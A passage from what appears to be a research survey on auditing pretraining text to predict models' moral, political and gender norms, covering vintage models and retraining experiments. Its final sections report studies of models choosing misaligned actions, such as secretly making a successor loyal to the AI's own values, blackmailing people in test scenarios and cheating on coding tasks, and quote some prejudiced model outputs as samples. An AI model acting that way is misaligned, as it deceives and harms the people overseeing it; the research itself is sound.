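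Some of the corpus scores also look odd. In *Trump v. Vance*, the court let state prosecutors pursue the president's tax records. About 61% of the public and 86% of Democrats agreed with the ruling, yet the Dolma documents score only 1.51 out of 5 for support. Perhaps the keywords matched articles about some other dispute over Trump's taxes, or the rating model confused the two sides. An auditor should read a few dozen of these documents before drawing conclusions from the gap between corpus and public, since a few such errors among 32 cases could produce much of it.

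Another problem is that Llama 3 70B rated the documents and was also one of the eight models tested. If a bias about a ruling affects its ratings of articles on that ruling, the corpus scores will shift towards its answers and those of models with similar biases. Human ratings agreed with it fairly well (0.68), but that level of agreement is too low to rule out a bias shared by its ratings and its answers.

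Models and corpora can also resemble each other for reasons outside pretraining. The people who write example answers and rate responses for post-training probably have much in common with the people who write long articles about the Supreme Court. An assistant could therefore pick up its opinions from the raters and still match Dolma. Xu and colleagues looked for a correlation with the post-training data and found none. But only 15 of the 32 cases appeared in one of the two datasets, and 10 in the other, so the search had little chance of finding one.

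### Occupations, and two meanings of "amplification"

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares far more items, examining gender associations for 220 occupations in Dolma and the first OLMo model. The researchers sampled 100,000 documents for each occupation and measured how often it appeared in the same sentence as gendered words. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

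Then they had the base model and two post-trained versions write about people in each job. They used 23 prompts and four settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and collected 50 responses for every combination of job, prompt and setting, or about a million responses per model. They counted a response only if all its gendered words were of one gender.

| Source of the text | Average distance from an even split | Average change in women's share compared with Dolma |
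|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| After fine-tuning on example dialogues | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| After further training on preferred answers | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

The base model's shares correlated strongly with Dolma's across all prompts and settings, but after post-training the correlation was only moderate to low. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplifies the bias in its training data, though they use "amplify" in two ways. Their formula subtracts women's share in the corpus from women's share in the output and counts a positive result as amplification. By that formula the base model *de-amplifies*, since women's share fell. When they say the base model amplifies bias, they mean that women, already underrepresented in Dolma, are even rarer in the model's output.

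Another common definition uses the distance from an even split. If T is women's percentage in the training data and G is their percentage in the output, amplification is |G − 50| − |T − 50|. Some invented cases show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Occupation | Women's share in corpus | Women's share in output | Change in share | Change in distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 25% | 10% | −15 | +15 |
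| Engineer | 25% | 60% | +35 | −15 |
| Engineer | 25% | 80% | +55 | +5 |
| Homemaker | 85% | 95% | +10 | +10 |

In the last row, women's share rises as it does for the engineer, but here the output becomes more stereotyped. Averaging these changes over all occupations mixes the two effects. The distance measure can stay the same even when a model swings from mostly men to mostly women. The final OLMo model comes close to this. Its average distance is 0.25, the same as Dolma's, although women's share rose by 27 points. In the life and social sciences, women's share rose by 52 points and the distance rose from 0.24 to 0.31, with women now in the majority. In construction, women's share rose by only 10 points, so the model still distinguished men's jobs from women's to some extent. Auditors should report both the signed change and the distance for each occupation.

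The base model's 8.5-point fall may also come partly from how words were counted. The paper describes discarding model responses that contain both male and female words, but not discarding such sentences from the corpus. Suppose that of 100 passages, 60 contain one male word, 20 contain one female word and 20 contain one of each. If all the words are counted, female words make up 40 of 120, or 33%. If the mixed passages are dropped, they make up 20 of 80, or 25%, which is eight points lower for the same text.

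Post-training makes it harder to predict a model's behaviour from its training data. Male words made up 61% of the gendered words near occupations in the example dialogues, yet training on these dialogues raised women's share in the model's output. The dialogues, at 39% female, were still more balanced than Dolma, but women's share rose more than this seems to explain. In the next stage, the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers leaned male by 12.8% on average, and the rejected ones by 20.4%. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference pushed the model towards women. If so, an audit of preference data has to measure the difference within pairs, because a total for the dataset would wrongly suggest a push towards men.

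The base and post-trained models also received different prompts. The base model continued fragments such as "The plumber works", while the post-trained models responded to requests to describe a specific person in the job. Varying the prompt within each set made little difference, but no model received both sets, so the difference in prompts may explain some of the apparent effect of post-training.

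### When prompts don't resemble the training text

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) gives the best estimate of how much such a mismatch can matter. It compares photographs in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an image model, with pictures the model generated for 62 occupations. At first, the model seemed to exaggerate gender imbalances by an average of 12.6 percentage points on the distance measure.

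Training captions often mention gender when it is unexpected. Of the captions on pictures of female mechanics, 68% included a gender word, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The prompt "a photo of the face of an engineer" has no gender word, so it resembles only the captions that also lack one. Women appeared in 25% of all the training pictures of engineers, but in only 10% of those without a gender word in the caption. They also appeared in 10% of the generated pictures, so for engineers the model almost exactly reproduced the proportion of women in the training pictures whose captions resembled the prompt.

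| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions mentioning the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.7 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.8 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts, without gender words | 4.4 points |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared. The same could happen with text, because writers tend to leave out what they regard as normal. Phrases such as "female engineer" and "woman engineer" add female words to a count, but they are weak evidence of which pronoun follows "The engineer works". Nobody has repeated the analysis on Dolma. An auditor could do so by collecting sentences that open like the prompts, with no gender word in the opening, and counting the first pronoun that follows it.

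A corpus can also influence a model even when the two measures match poorly. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) studies how models rank news outlets. It searched several candidate corpora for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards", and found that the counts didn't match the models' rankings. But the count treats an article accusing a newspaper of abandoning journalistic standards the same as one praising it, and the models' actual training data is private. The result shows that this count predicts the rankings poorly, but a stance score for each outlet might do better.

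### A sharper test

The most useful improvement would be to predict the *differences* between models. Suppose two corpora and the models trained on them have these invented stance scores:

| Issue | Corpus A | Corpus B | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Model A correlates with its corpus at 0.94, and model B with its own at 1. But on every issue where corpus A is more favourable than corpus B, model A is less favourable than model B. The correlation between the corpus differences and the model differences is −1. The models' resemblance to their corpora therefore doesn't come from what distinguishes one corpus from the other. Subtracting one corpus's scores from the other's removes everything the two have in common, including the general leaning of English-language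 web text, and most of the labeller's slant.

This test needs issues on which the corpora's scores differ by more than the measurement error. The eight broad policies don't qualify, because the corpora's scores on them correlate at 0.99. Narrower questions might produce larger differences, as might comparing a web corpus with one made largely of older books. Before seeing any model's answers, the auditor should use the corpora to choose the questions and write down which model they expect to score higher on each.

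More items would also help. Ceron and colleagues combined 239 statements into eight issues. If they had also measured the documents' stance on each statement, and the statements were independent, a correlation of 0.87 would have had an interval of about 0.84 to 0.90. But many documents wouldn't address a specific proposal about childcare, and related statements aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

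For base models, it would be better to drop the questionnaire. The auditor can take a passage from the held-out part of the corpus, stop just before the writer takes a side, and compare the probabilities the model gives to two continuations. For a passage about wives and husbands, these might be "obey" and "refuse". Predicting continuations is the task the base model was trained on, so the result doesn't depend on whether it can follow a survey format.

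These comparisons cannot fully rule out shared causes, because two developers who choose different text may also train their models differently. Only retraining models on altered corpora can rule such causes out.

### What post-training changes

Most people use a model after post-training, so an audit of pretraining text has to predict behaviour across that later step. A standard form of post-training rewards preferred responses and penalises the model for moving away from its base version. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the mathematics. If one response gets a reward that is higher by Δ than another's, the ideal result of training is

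new odds = old odds × exp(βΔ)

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Take a base model that continues "a good wife should" with "obey" 60% of the time and "speak" 40% of the time, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. If raters favour "speak" by a reward of 0.5 and β is 2, the share of "obey" falls to 36%. If β is 10, it falls to 1%. The base model's odds are still in the formula, so in principle the corpus still matters, but a weak penalty lets a small preference among raters outweigh it.

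A model's starting point can matter a great deal when training is less forceful. Liu and colleagues, who trained models on survey answers in known proportions, made eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B with political preferences ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. Fine-tuning each copy again on example answers brought it back to balance when 40% to 60% of the new examples came from either side. But when the copies were instead trained on preferred and rejected answers, a balanced dataset left each one close to where it had started, so an auditor who examined only that dataset would have wrongly predicted eleven balanced models. To become balanced, copies with an extreme preference needed data with a clear majority from the other side.

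In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to see whether base models already distinguish the five moral foundations. They gave seven base models and their post-trained versions short scenarios in which someone violates one of the foundations, and derived a direction for each foundation from the models' internal activity, using the same subtraction as for persona vectors. They then tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation lay further along its direction than posts about ordinary social conventions.

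All five moral foundations were distinguishable in all seven base models. Some of the separation was slight. The paper reports only that every score was above 0.55, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Authority was typically the most distinct foundation and loyalty the least. Post-training changed how distinct the foundations were, and the changes varied by developer. Care became more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and purity more distinct in Mistral 7B, while all five foundations became less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B.

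Yu and colleagues also added each direction to the models' activity while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 cases, endorsement of the corresponding moral foundation rose or fell roughly in line with the amount added. Post-training made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive to these additions, but made Llama 3.1 8B more than three times as responsive.

This supports the idea that pretraining text teaches a model to recognise different kinds of moral concern. It doesn't show which norms the model favours, because a model must recognise appeals to authority even to reject them. The study didn't measure a corpus, so it can't show whether foundations mentioned more often in the training text are more distinct. Yu and colleagues see the results as support for several moral foundations over a single one based on harm, but they started with scenarios already sorted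 into five groups, so finding five directions is less surprising.

Post-training can also make a view harder to elicit from a model. Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions in which two cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different choices. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one side, and did this for each side of six such pairs. On neutral questions, the models soon chose the trained side almost every time, even on topics missing from the training data.

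With more training, the models also became worse at choosing the opposing value when told to. At the start, they could follow either value reliably. By the end, Llama 3.1 could almost never follow the opposing one, and it could no longer identify which answer expressed it. A little extra training in identifying the answers restored both abilities from near zero to over 90%, while the model mostly kept its new default. The prompts for the two tasks had similar wording, so some of this recovery may reflect practice with the format. But the recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the opposing view hard to elicit without erasing it.

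Unlike commercial assistants, these models were deliberately given one-sided training, so the loss may not be the same size in both. It is still a problem for anyone who compares a corpus with a finished assistant by recording the assistant's default opinion. If a tenth of the corpus defends wifely obedience and the assistant never does, the auditor can't tell whether the assistant learned nothing from those passages or learned their view and later stopped expressing it. Asking the assistant to defend each side helps, preferably in its own words, because some of the models that could no longer pick the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in free text.

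## Testing with models trained only on old text

To predict how two models will differ, an auditor needs two corpora with clearly different norms, and modern web corpora are too similar. The auditor can instead compare a modern model with a *vintage model*, which learns only from text published before a chosen year. Books and newspapers from before 1931 differ sharply from the modern web on marriage, race and punishment. Historians have described many of these older norms, so the auditor can check the measurements against their work. If an audit of Victorian sermons finds that most of them favour equal authority for husbands and wives, the method is probably at fault.

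### Talkie and other vintage models

In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie-1930, a language model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also released a second model trained on modern web text. According to talkie-lm, the project's Hugging Face page, the second model has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computation. Differences between the two base models should therefore come mostly from the training text.

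Outsiders can't read that text. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison quotes Levine as saying the team will do its best to share the data, or at least scripts to reproduce it.

Calling talkie "an LM from 1930" can also mislead, because 1930 is the cutoff and much of the text is older, as Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* points out. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) criticises the slogan for suggesting that users are talking to someone from the past. An auditor should expect talkie's corpus to contain text from several periods with conflicting norms, just as a web corpus does.

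TypewriterLM is smaller but easier to audit, because Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) released its corpus along with the model. Their paper, *A Language Model from 1913*, reports 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Digitised books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of the corpus. The rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and trial records.

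Ranke-4B is a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, so comparing them could show how a model's answers change as its corpus includes later years. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth report in *History LLMs* that these models reproduce the normative judgements of their period more reliably than models that have only been told to act as if they lived then. The article includes no measurements of this.

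### Why not adapt a modern model?

Fine-tuning a modern model on old books takes much less compute than training a new one, and prompting it to write like a Victorian takes even less. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested both methods in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A separate model then estimated the date of each continuation. The estimates varied widely but peaked in the 21st century, and giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one didn't help.

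Fine-tuning worked better. After training on about 2,000 period passages, GPT-4o mini produced continuations whose estimated dates closely matched those of real ones. So did GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. But expert readers could often tell the difference. Asked to pick the answer from a real period source out of four, they chose correctly 56% of the time. They chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time and answers from two unmodified models the rest of the time.

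In an earlier round, experts judged single answers as plausible or implausible for 1914, and their agreement was only moderate (0.55, where 0 is chance). One difficulty was deciding "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" An audit of books from 1914 could help answer that question by measuring how common such attitudes were in print.

Despite these problems, researchers have used fine-tuned models to study how norms changed. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, collected 593 popular novels, mostly bestsellers, from 1950 to 2019. They called the collection BookPAGE and fine-tuned separate copies of three models on each decade. Then they had each copy complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is...", 50 times each, and GPT-4 classified the person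 described. They report that women in leadership roles rose from 8% to 22% of responses. Those figures come from this one prompt and one model, Llama 3 70B:

| Decade of the novels | Woman | Man | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 60% | 32% |
| 1960s | 4% | 50% | 46% |
| 1970s | 8% | 62% | 30% |
| 1980s | 4% | 62% | 34% |
| 1990s | 12% | 36% | 52% |
| 2000s | 12% | 36% | 52% |
| 2010s | 22% | 42% | 36% |

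The rise from 8% to 22% is only from 4 responses to 11. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time under an exact test, so the rise could be due to chance. The drop in responses describing men after the 1980s is more convincing, though in the 1990s and 2000s about half of the responses didn't clearly describe a man or a woman.

A bigger problem is that the word "CEO" never appears in the 1950s novels, so anything the model has learned about CEOs must come from its original training on modern text. The novels may have shifted its general associations with men and women in authority, and its answer mixes the two sources. Madhusudan and colleagues count it as an advantage that the model can answer about a word missing from the novels, since word embeddings can't measure one.

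They also argue that the biases come from the novels, not the original models, because all three models mostly described nurses as women and CEOs as men. But one would expect that from almost any large English corpus. The models disagreed on a less stereotyped role, the top student in a physics class. Averaged over the decades, Gemini described a woman in 47% of responses and Mixtral in only 15%, although both were trained on the same novels.

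Two other studies continued the pretraining of BERT, a word-guessing model from 2018, on text from particular decades and compared the results with surveys. In *Comparing Gender Bias in Lexical Semantics and World Knowledge*, Ge, Gu and colleagues used about 31 million words of American text from the 1990s. They measured whether each adjective's vector was closer to words for women or for men, and compared the results with a 1990 survey of gender stereotypes. Before the extra training, BERT matched the survey less well than simple word embeddings built from the same text, which explained only about 10% of the variation. Afterwards, BERT's lower layers matched the survey better than the embeddings did. GPT-2, whose design is closest to that of today's chat models, improved least.

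*When More Data Is Not Enough* covered the 1910s to the 2010s and found that the best match for a survey didn't always come from the survey's decade. The study also compared the models with the share of women in each occupation in the 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. The three sets of results rose and fell almost together across the models and differed mainly in level. The study interprets this as a sign that language records long-lasting social structure. A simpler explanation is that occupations with many women in the 1950s mostly still had many in the 1990s, so the three comparisons were similar to begin with. BERT's original training on modern text could also have blurred differences between the decades.

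These studies compared models with surveys, employment figures or known historical trends. None of them measured a norm in the books and then looked for it in the model. A mismatch could therefore mean that the model learned its corpus badly, or that it learned the corpus well but the novelists disagreed with the public.

### The 1930 model's moral verdicts

The clearest measurements of a vintage model's norms come from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared talkie with GPT-5.5 on twelve moral questions adapted from old opinion polls. The subjects were:

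- married women's paid work, and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion, sex before marriage and same-sex relations
- marriage between people of different races
- the death penalty, euthanasia and hitting children as punishment
- police permits for buying guns, and whether an openly homosexual person may teach

Talkie couldn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence. For example, a 1936 poll asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The new version described a wife in that position taking a job and ended at the word "is", so the model had to supply a one-word judgement. A second prompt then asked for the reason. The researchers drew 25 answers per question from each model and usually took the majority verdict as that model's position.

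The models gave opposite answers to ten of the twelve questions. Talkie's answers described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage", and hitting a misbehaving child as "justifiable", though its answers on hitting children and on euthanasia were split.

The ten-out-of-twelve result overstates how far the models differ on morality in general, because the researchers looked for contested subjects. They took four questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, starting from those on which opinion had changed most. They also had to restrict GPT-5.5 to two options, because in 94 of 300 initial attempts it commented on the question without taking a side.

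As a historical check, Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's verdicts on eight of the questions with the oldest available Gallup results, and they agreed on five. Flipping a coin for each question would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, after the end of talkie's corpus, and they surveyed the public, whereas talkie was trained on published writing. The check therefore provides little evidence about whether talkie reproduces its corpus.

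GPT-5.5 isn't a matched comparison either, because it is far more capable and had different post-training. The researchers acknowledge that talkie's web-trained twin would have been a better comparison. They were mainly interested in how people react to such a model. Among 240 participants, those who interacted with talkie became less inclined to think people were more moral a century ago.

The prompt also affects how much prejudice a vintage model shows. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained small models on Polish text from before 1918. When a prompt began with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model produced the antisemitic stereotype of a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Another invented population statistics. After a neutral opening for a news item from Warsaw, the same model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. An auditor therefore has to compare responses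 to a prompt that names a group with the corpus passages about that group, and responses to neutral prompts with a random sample of the corpus.

### What can spoil the test

Text written after the cutoff can leak into a vintage corpus. Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. Talkie's chat version gave correct information about 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For one version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. One cause of leakage was that library catalogues may date a journal by the year of its first volume, so later volumes passed the date filter. Luo and colleagues traced an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such a source.

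These rates are reassuringly low, but they only cover events that a model can recall. Talkie failed on nearly half of the events from its own period, so the test could miss a lot of later text in its training data. Luo and colleagues also warn that later social values would be harder to detect than later facts. An essay from 1970 on equality in marriage could influence a model's answers without mentioning any event. If the corpus is public, an auditor can at least search it for phrases such as "World War II" and see what kinds of documents contain them.

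Chat training can also introduce modern values. Talkie's developers fine-tuned it on questions and answers extracted from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. Then they had a modern language model judge its replies, and trained it towards the ones the judge preferred. This was meant to make talkie better at following instructions, but the judge may also have preferred replies with modern views. Even a slight preference for such views could outweigh what talkie learned from its corpus, if the penalty for moving away from the base model was weak. The etiquette manuals might instead strengthen older norms, since they state so many of them. Nobody seems to have measured either effect on talkie's moral answers, so an audit should test the base model.

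Vintage corpora also represent published authors much better than the people around them. Those who could write, publish and have their work preserved were wealthier and better connected than most, so talkie's answers can't be treated as the opinions of people in 1930. This bias matters less for testing an audit, where the question is whether the model resembles its corpus, even an unrepresentative one.

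A harder problem is that a model may average over the writers it learned from. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions drawn from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies a context, often including who is writing. One question is about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the correct answer is the one given by Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu credited Indians themselves. One of the wrong answers, taken from an 1882 report by the colonial government, credits Macaulay. Both are authentic period views, so a model can't identify Basu's answer just by sounding old.

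The researchers first measured how often each model assigned the highest probability to the right answer. On questions like the one about Macaulay, which call for a short passage in a particular writer's voice, the talkie base model scored 24.9% and its twin 13.6%. With three to seven wrong answers per question, guessing would score roughly 12% to 25%. On fill-in-the-blank questions, talkie scored 39.5% and the twin 18.2%. Some of talkie's lead must come from style, because many of the wrong answers are in modern prose, to which a web-trained model assigns higher probability. Talkie's low score on the first kind of question suggests that it only weakly captures how writers within its period differed.

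When the models wrote their own answers, the ranking reversed. On a scale where authentic answers average 90, talkie's chat version scored 32.9 on the questions that required writing in a period voice, and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7. Modern models now do this much better than GPT-4o did, but Underwood and colleagues found that they exaggerate whatever differs from the present. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" too often, and their women may be too pious. This is a serious flaw for a study of norms, because a modern model playing a Victorian might defend wifely obedience more strongly than Victorian authors did. An auditor who used it in place of a vintage model would then be measuring a modern stereotype of the period.

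### The comparison nobody has made

No one appears to have published a study that measures norms in a vintage corpus and uses them to predict the model's answers in advance. One obstacle is that talkie, which has a matched twin, has no public corpus. TypewriterLM's corpus is public, but the model has no twin. An auditor could compare it today with an early saved copy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose corpus is also public. TypewriterLM trained on about 140 billion tokens, counting repeats, and Olmo 3 would have seen a similar amount of text after about 2.4% of its pretraining. The match would be rougher than talkie's with its twin, because TypewriterLM and Olmo 3 differ in more than their training text.

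As in the previous section's test of differences, the auditor would calculate stance scores for a few dozen norms in both corpora, then subtract each norm's modern score from its old one to predict how the models will differ.

Both base models would then continue passages that neither had trained on. If a model gives probability s to an ending that supports the norm and o to one that opposes it, its score is

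m = (s − o) / (s + o)

which runs from −1 to 1, like a stance score. Both endings should be about the same length and in the same style. Otherwise the vintage model may prefer one simply because it sounds older.

An audit is useful only if its predictions are more accurate than the simple guess anyone could make, that old books are more old-fashioned. In this invented example, the simple guess is that the vintage model will support every old-fashioned norm more strongly than the modern one, with the same gap for each norm.

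| Norm | Old corpus | Web corpus | Audit's prediction | Simple guess | Actual difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wives should obey their husbands | 0.5 | −0.7 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Parents may hit their children | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Drinking alcohol is wrong | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Duelling is honourable | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| People should keep their promises | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

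The audit's predictions correlate with the actual differences at 0.98, compared with 0.57 for the simple guess. Duelling is the most informative row because the simple guess fails there. Most authors in this imaginary old corpus already opposed duelling, which only someone who had measured the corpus would know. A real test should include many such cases, along with norms that have hardly changed.

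The same design can test for blurring. If the audit finds that sermons support obedience much more than novels do, the vintage model should favour the supporting ending more often after the opening of a sermon than after the opening of a novel. Underwood and colleagues propose a similar experiment, which would take advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure how the probability a model assigns to it changes with the stated date, country and genre. They concluded that no model they tested was yet good enough to be a firm basis for the experiment. A failed prediction could therefore come from a weak model or a bad audit. Checking first that the model can tell a sermon from a novel would help to distinguish these causes.

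A successful prediction would still leave the cause uncertain. Old and modern corpora differ in religion, law, vocabulary and much else, so a model trained only on old text might favour wifely obedience even if its corpus contained no passages about it.

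## Testing by adding or removing documents and retraining

To find out whether passages about wifely obedience make a model favour it, an auditor can run a retraining test, training one model on a corpus that contains the passages and another on the same corpus without them. Because the auditor changes only the passages and chooses which model gets them, they are the cause of any difference between the models larger than chance would produce. Correlations between corpora and models can't establish this, because the corpora often differ in many ways at once, as those of a vintage model and a modern one do.

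The test has six steps:

1. Choose the content, and write down in advance what would count as an effect.
2. Remove it from the corpus, or add more of it.
3. Keep everything else the same, including the model's design and the number of training tokens.
4. Train both models.
5. Give both the same post-training.
6. Measure their behaviour before and after post-training, using questions that don't resemble the changed text.

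The third step is harder than it looks. Removing every passage that endorses obedience also removes a lot of sermons, so the model might change because it has read less religious prose. A third model helps here, trained on a corpus that has lost the same number of sermons on other subjects. If m is a model's stance score, the effect of the norm is

effect = m(norm removed) − m(comparable text removed)

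### Adding and removing talk about AI

The most thorough published test is about AI itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models that read about deceptive or power-hungry AI systems become more likely to act like them. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a shorter stage with longer and better documents. There were four versions of the training text:

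- Ordinary web text, unfiltered.
- Web text without most of its discussion of AI. A filter removed documents containing terms such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", or a word such as "robot" together with one such as "kills". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeats of other documents filled the gap.
- Unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well.
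- Unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which the AI behaves badly.

Other language models wrote the synthetic documents, in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots.

Each test question describes a dilemma and offers two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. Of the 4,174 questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts on AI safety, and the researchers also generated about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind from each of these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

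| Training text | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is large, and the similar fall on the textbook questions shows that the model didn't just memorise answers. But the textbook questions have the same format and similar dilemmas, so they differ only moderately from the added text.

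Negative documents had a much smaller effect, and none on the textbook questions. After identical post-training, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. An auditor using this corpus's stance towards AI to predict the finished model's behaviour would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

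The benefit of positive documents persisted after training on about two million example conversations, a round of preference training, and further training on Python code and multiple-choice questions. But the added documents barely changed the models' scores on the "Big Five" personality traits. Two collections of stories about virtuous characters, one of which gave Huckleberry Finn a steadfast AI companion, helped much less than the targeted documents. When the researchers fine-tuned the four models on narrowly harmful advice, all four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on documents about good AIs.

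In that last experiment, after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the filtered model answered a question about gender roles by saying that men "should hold the majority of decision-making power". Tice and colleagues chose this as an example of an extreme answer, so it doesn't show how common such answers were. The model's web text probably contained this view, and training on a different subject led the model to express it. An auditor who searched the medical data for gender roles would have had little reason to expect this answer.

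All the added and removed text was about AI, and the questions put to the base models identified them as AI. The models may have treated the documents as descriptions of the character they were supposed to play. Passages about husbands and wives don't describe the model, so applying these results to norms about gender or authority is an extrapolation. No one appears to have published a comparable test of such norms.

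### How far the effect reaches

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up with a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 of the positive documents from Tice and colleagues, or about 340 million tokens. A second trained on the same number of negative ones, and a third skipped this stage. All three then trained to reason on mathematics, coding and related problems, without any safety training.

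On the original questions, the three copies of the model ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than before, and smaller still on the textbook questions. The effect was even weaker in more realistic tests. On five of seven chat tests, the positive and negative copies scored about the same. On the other two, the positive copy did better in a scenario that tests whether the model will blackmail someone, and the negative copy did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. In tests where the copies acted as agents, such as coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

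Both copies trained on extra documents did at least as well as the third on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment makes alignment more salient to a model, however the AI in the documents behaves. But the third copy was given no other text in place of the documents. Another 340 million tokens on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, might have helped too, and only a control trained on such text could rule that out.

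Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got a more encouraging result in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained a model on documents about the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The rate of blackmail in one scenario fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't aimed at blackmail or similar temptations. The improvement in alignment lasted through reinforcement learning. These documents explained a character and its reasons, whereas those in the OpenAI experiment each described a choice in a particular dilemma. That could account for the different results, but the two companies also used different models and post-training.

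### Documents about animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied something closer to an ordinary moral norm. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand synthetic memos, research abstracts and news articles about animal welfare. The documents described institutions that considered animal welfare and got better results. They contained no instructions to care about animals, so the norm was mostly presupposed.

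The test had 26 questions, such as how a city should relocate a colony of foxes. A language model judged whether the answers took the animals' interests into account. For comparison, another copy of the tested model learned from questions and answers that favoured animals. Both copies then trained on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Training text | Score at first | After 2,500 unrelated examples | After 5,000 unrelated examples |
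|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about animals | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Questions and answers about animals | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

The documents' early lead may come partly from their quantity. The first copy learned from 5.12 million tokens about animals and the second from only 0.19 million, because only the answers counted towards the loss for the second.

By the last column, the animal documents have lost their lead over questions and answers on the same subject, but they still had an effect. In a separate comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a control on documents about urban density, made in the same way. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control scored 44.8%, a difference of about 11 points.

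The animal documents also raised scores on questions about compassion towards people, though they never mentioned people as objects of concern. They made no significant difference to scores on tests of power-seeking, acceptance of correction, resistance to jailbreaks or general ability.

Even this test doesn't isolate the effect of an ordinary norm, because many of the documents also claimed that well-behaved AI assistants come to empathise with non-humans of their own accord. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared documents with and without such a link to AI, and found that those with the link made the model more compassionate. A corpus full of kindness to animals might therefore have less influence than one that describes AI assistants as kind to animals. The evidence is also thin. The researchers asked each question 30 times, which reduces noise in the answers but doesn't show what would happen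 with other questions or a second training run.

### When the amount of text predicts the effect

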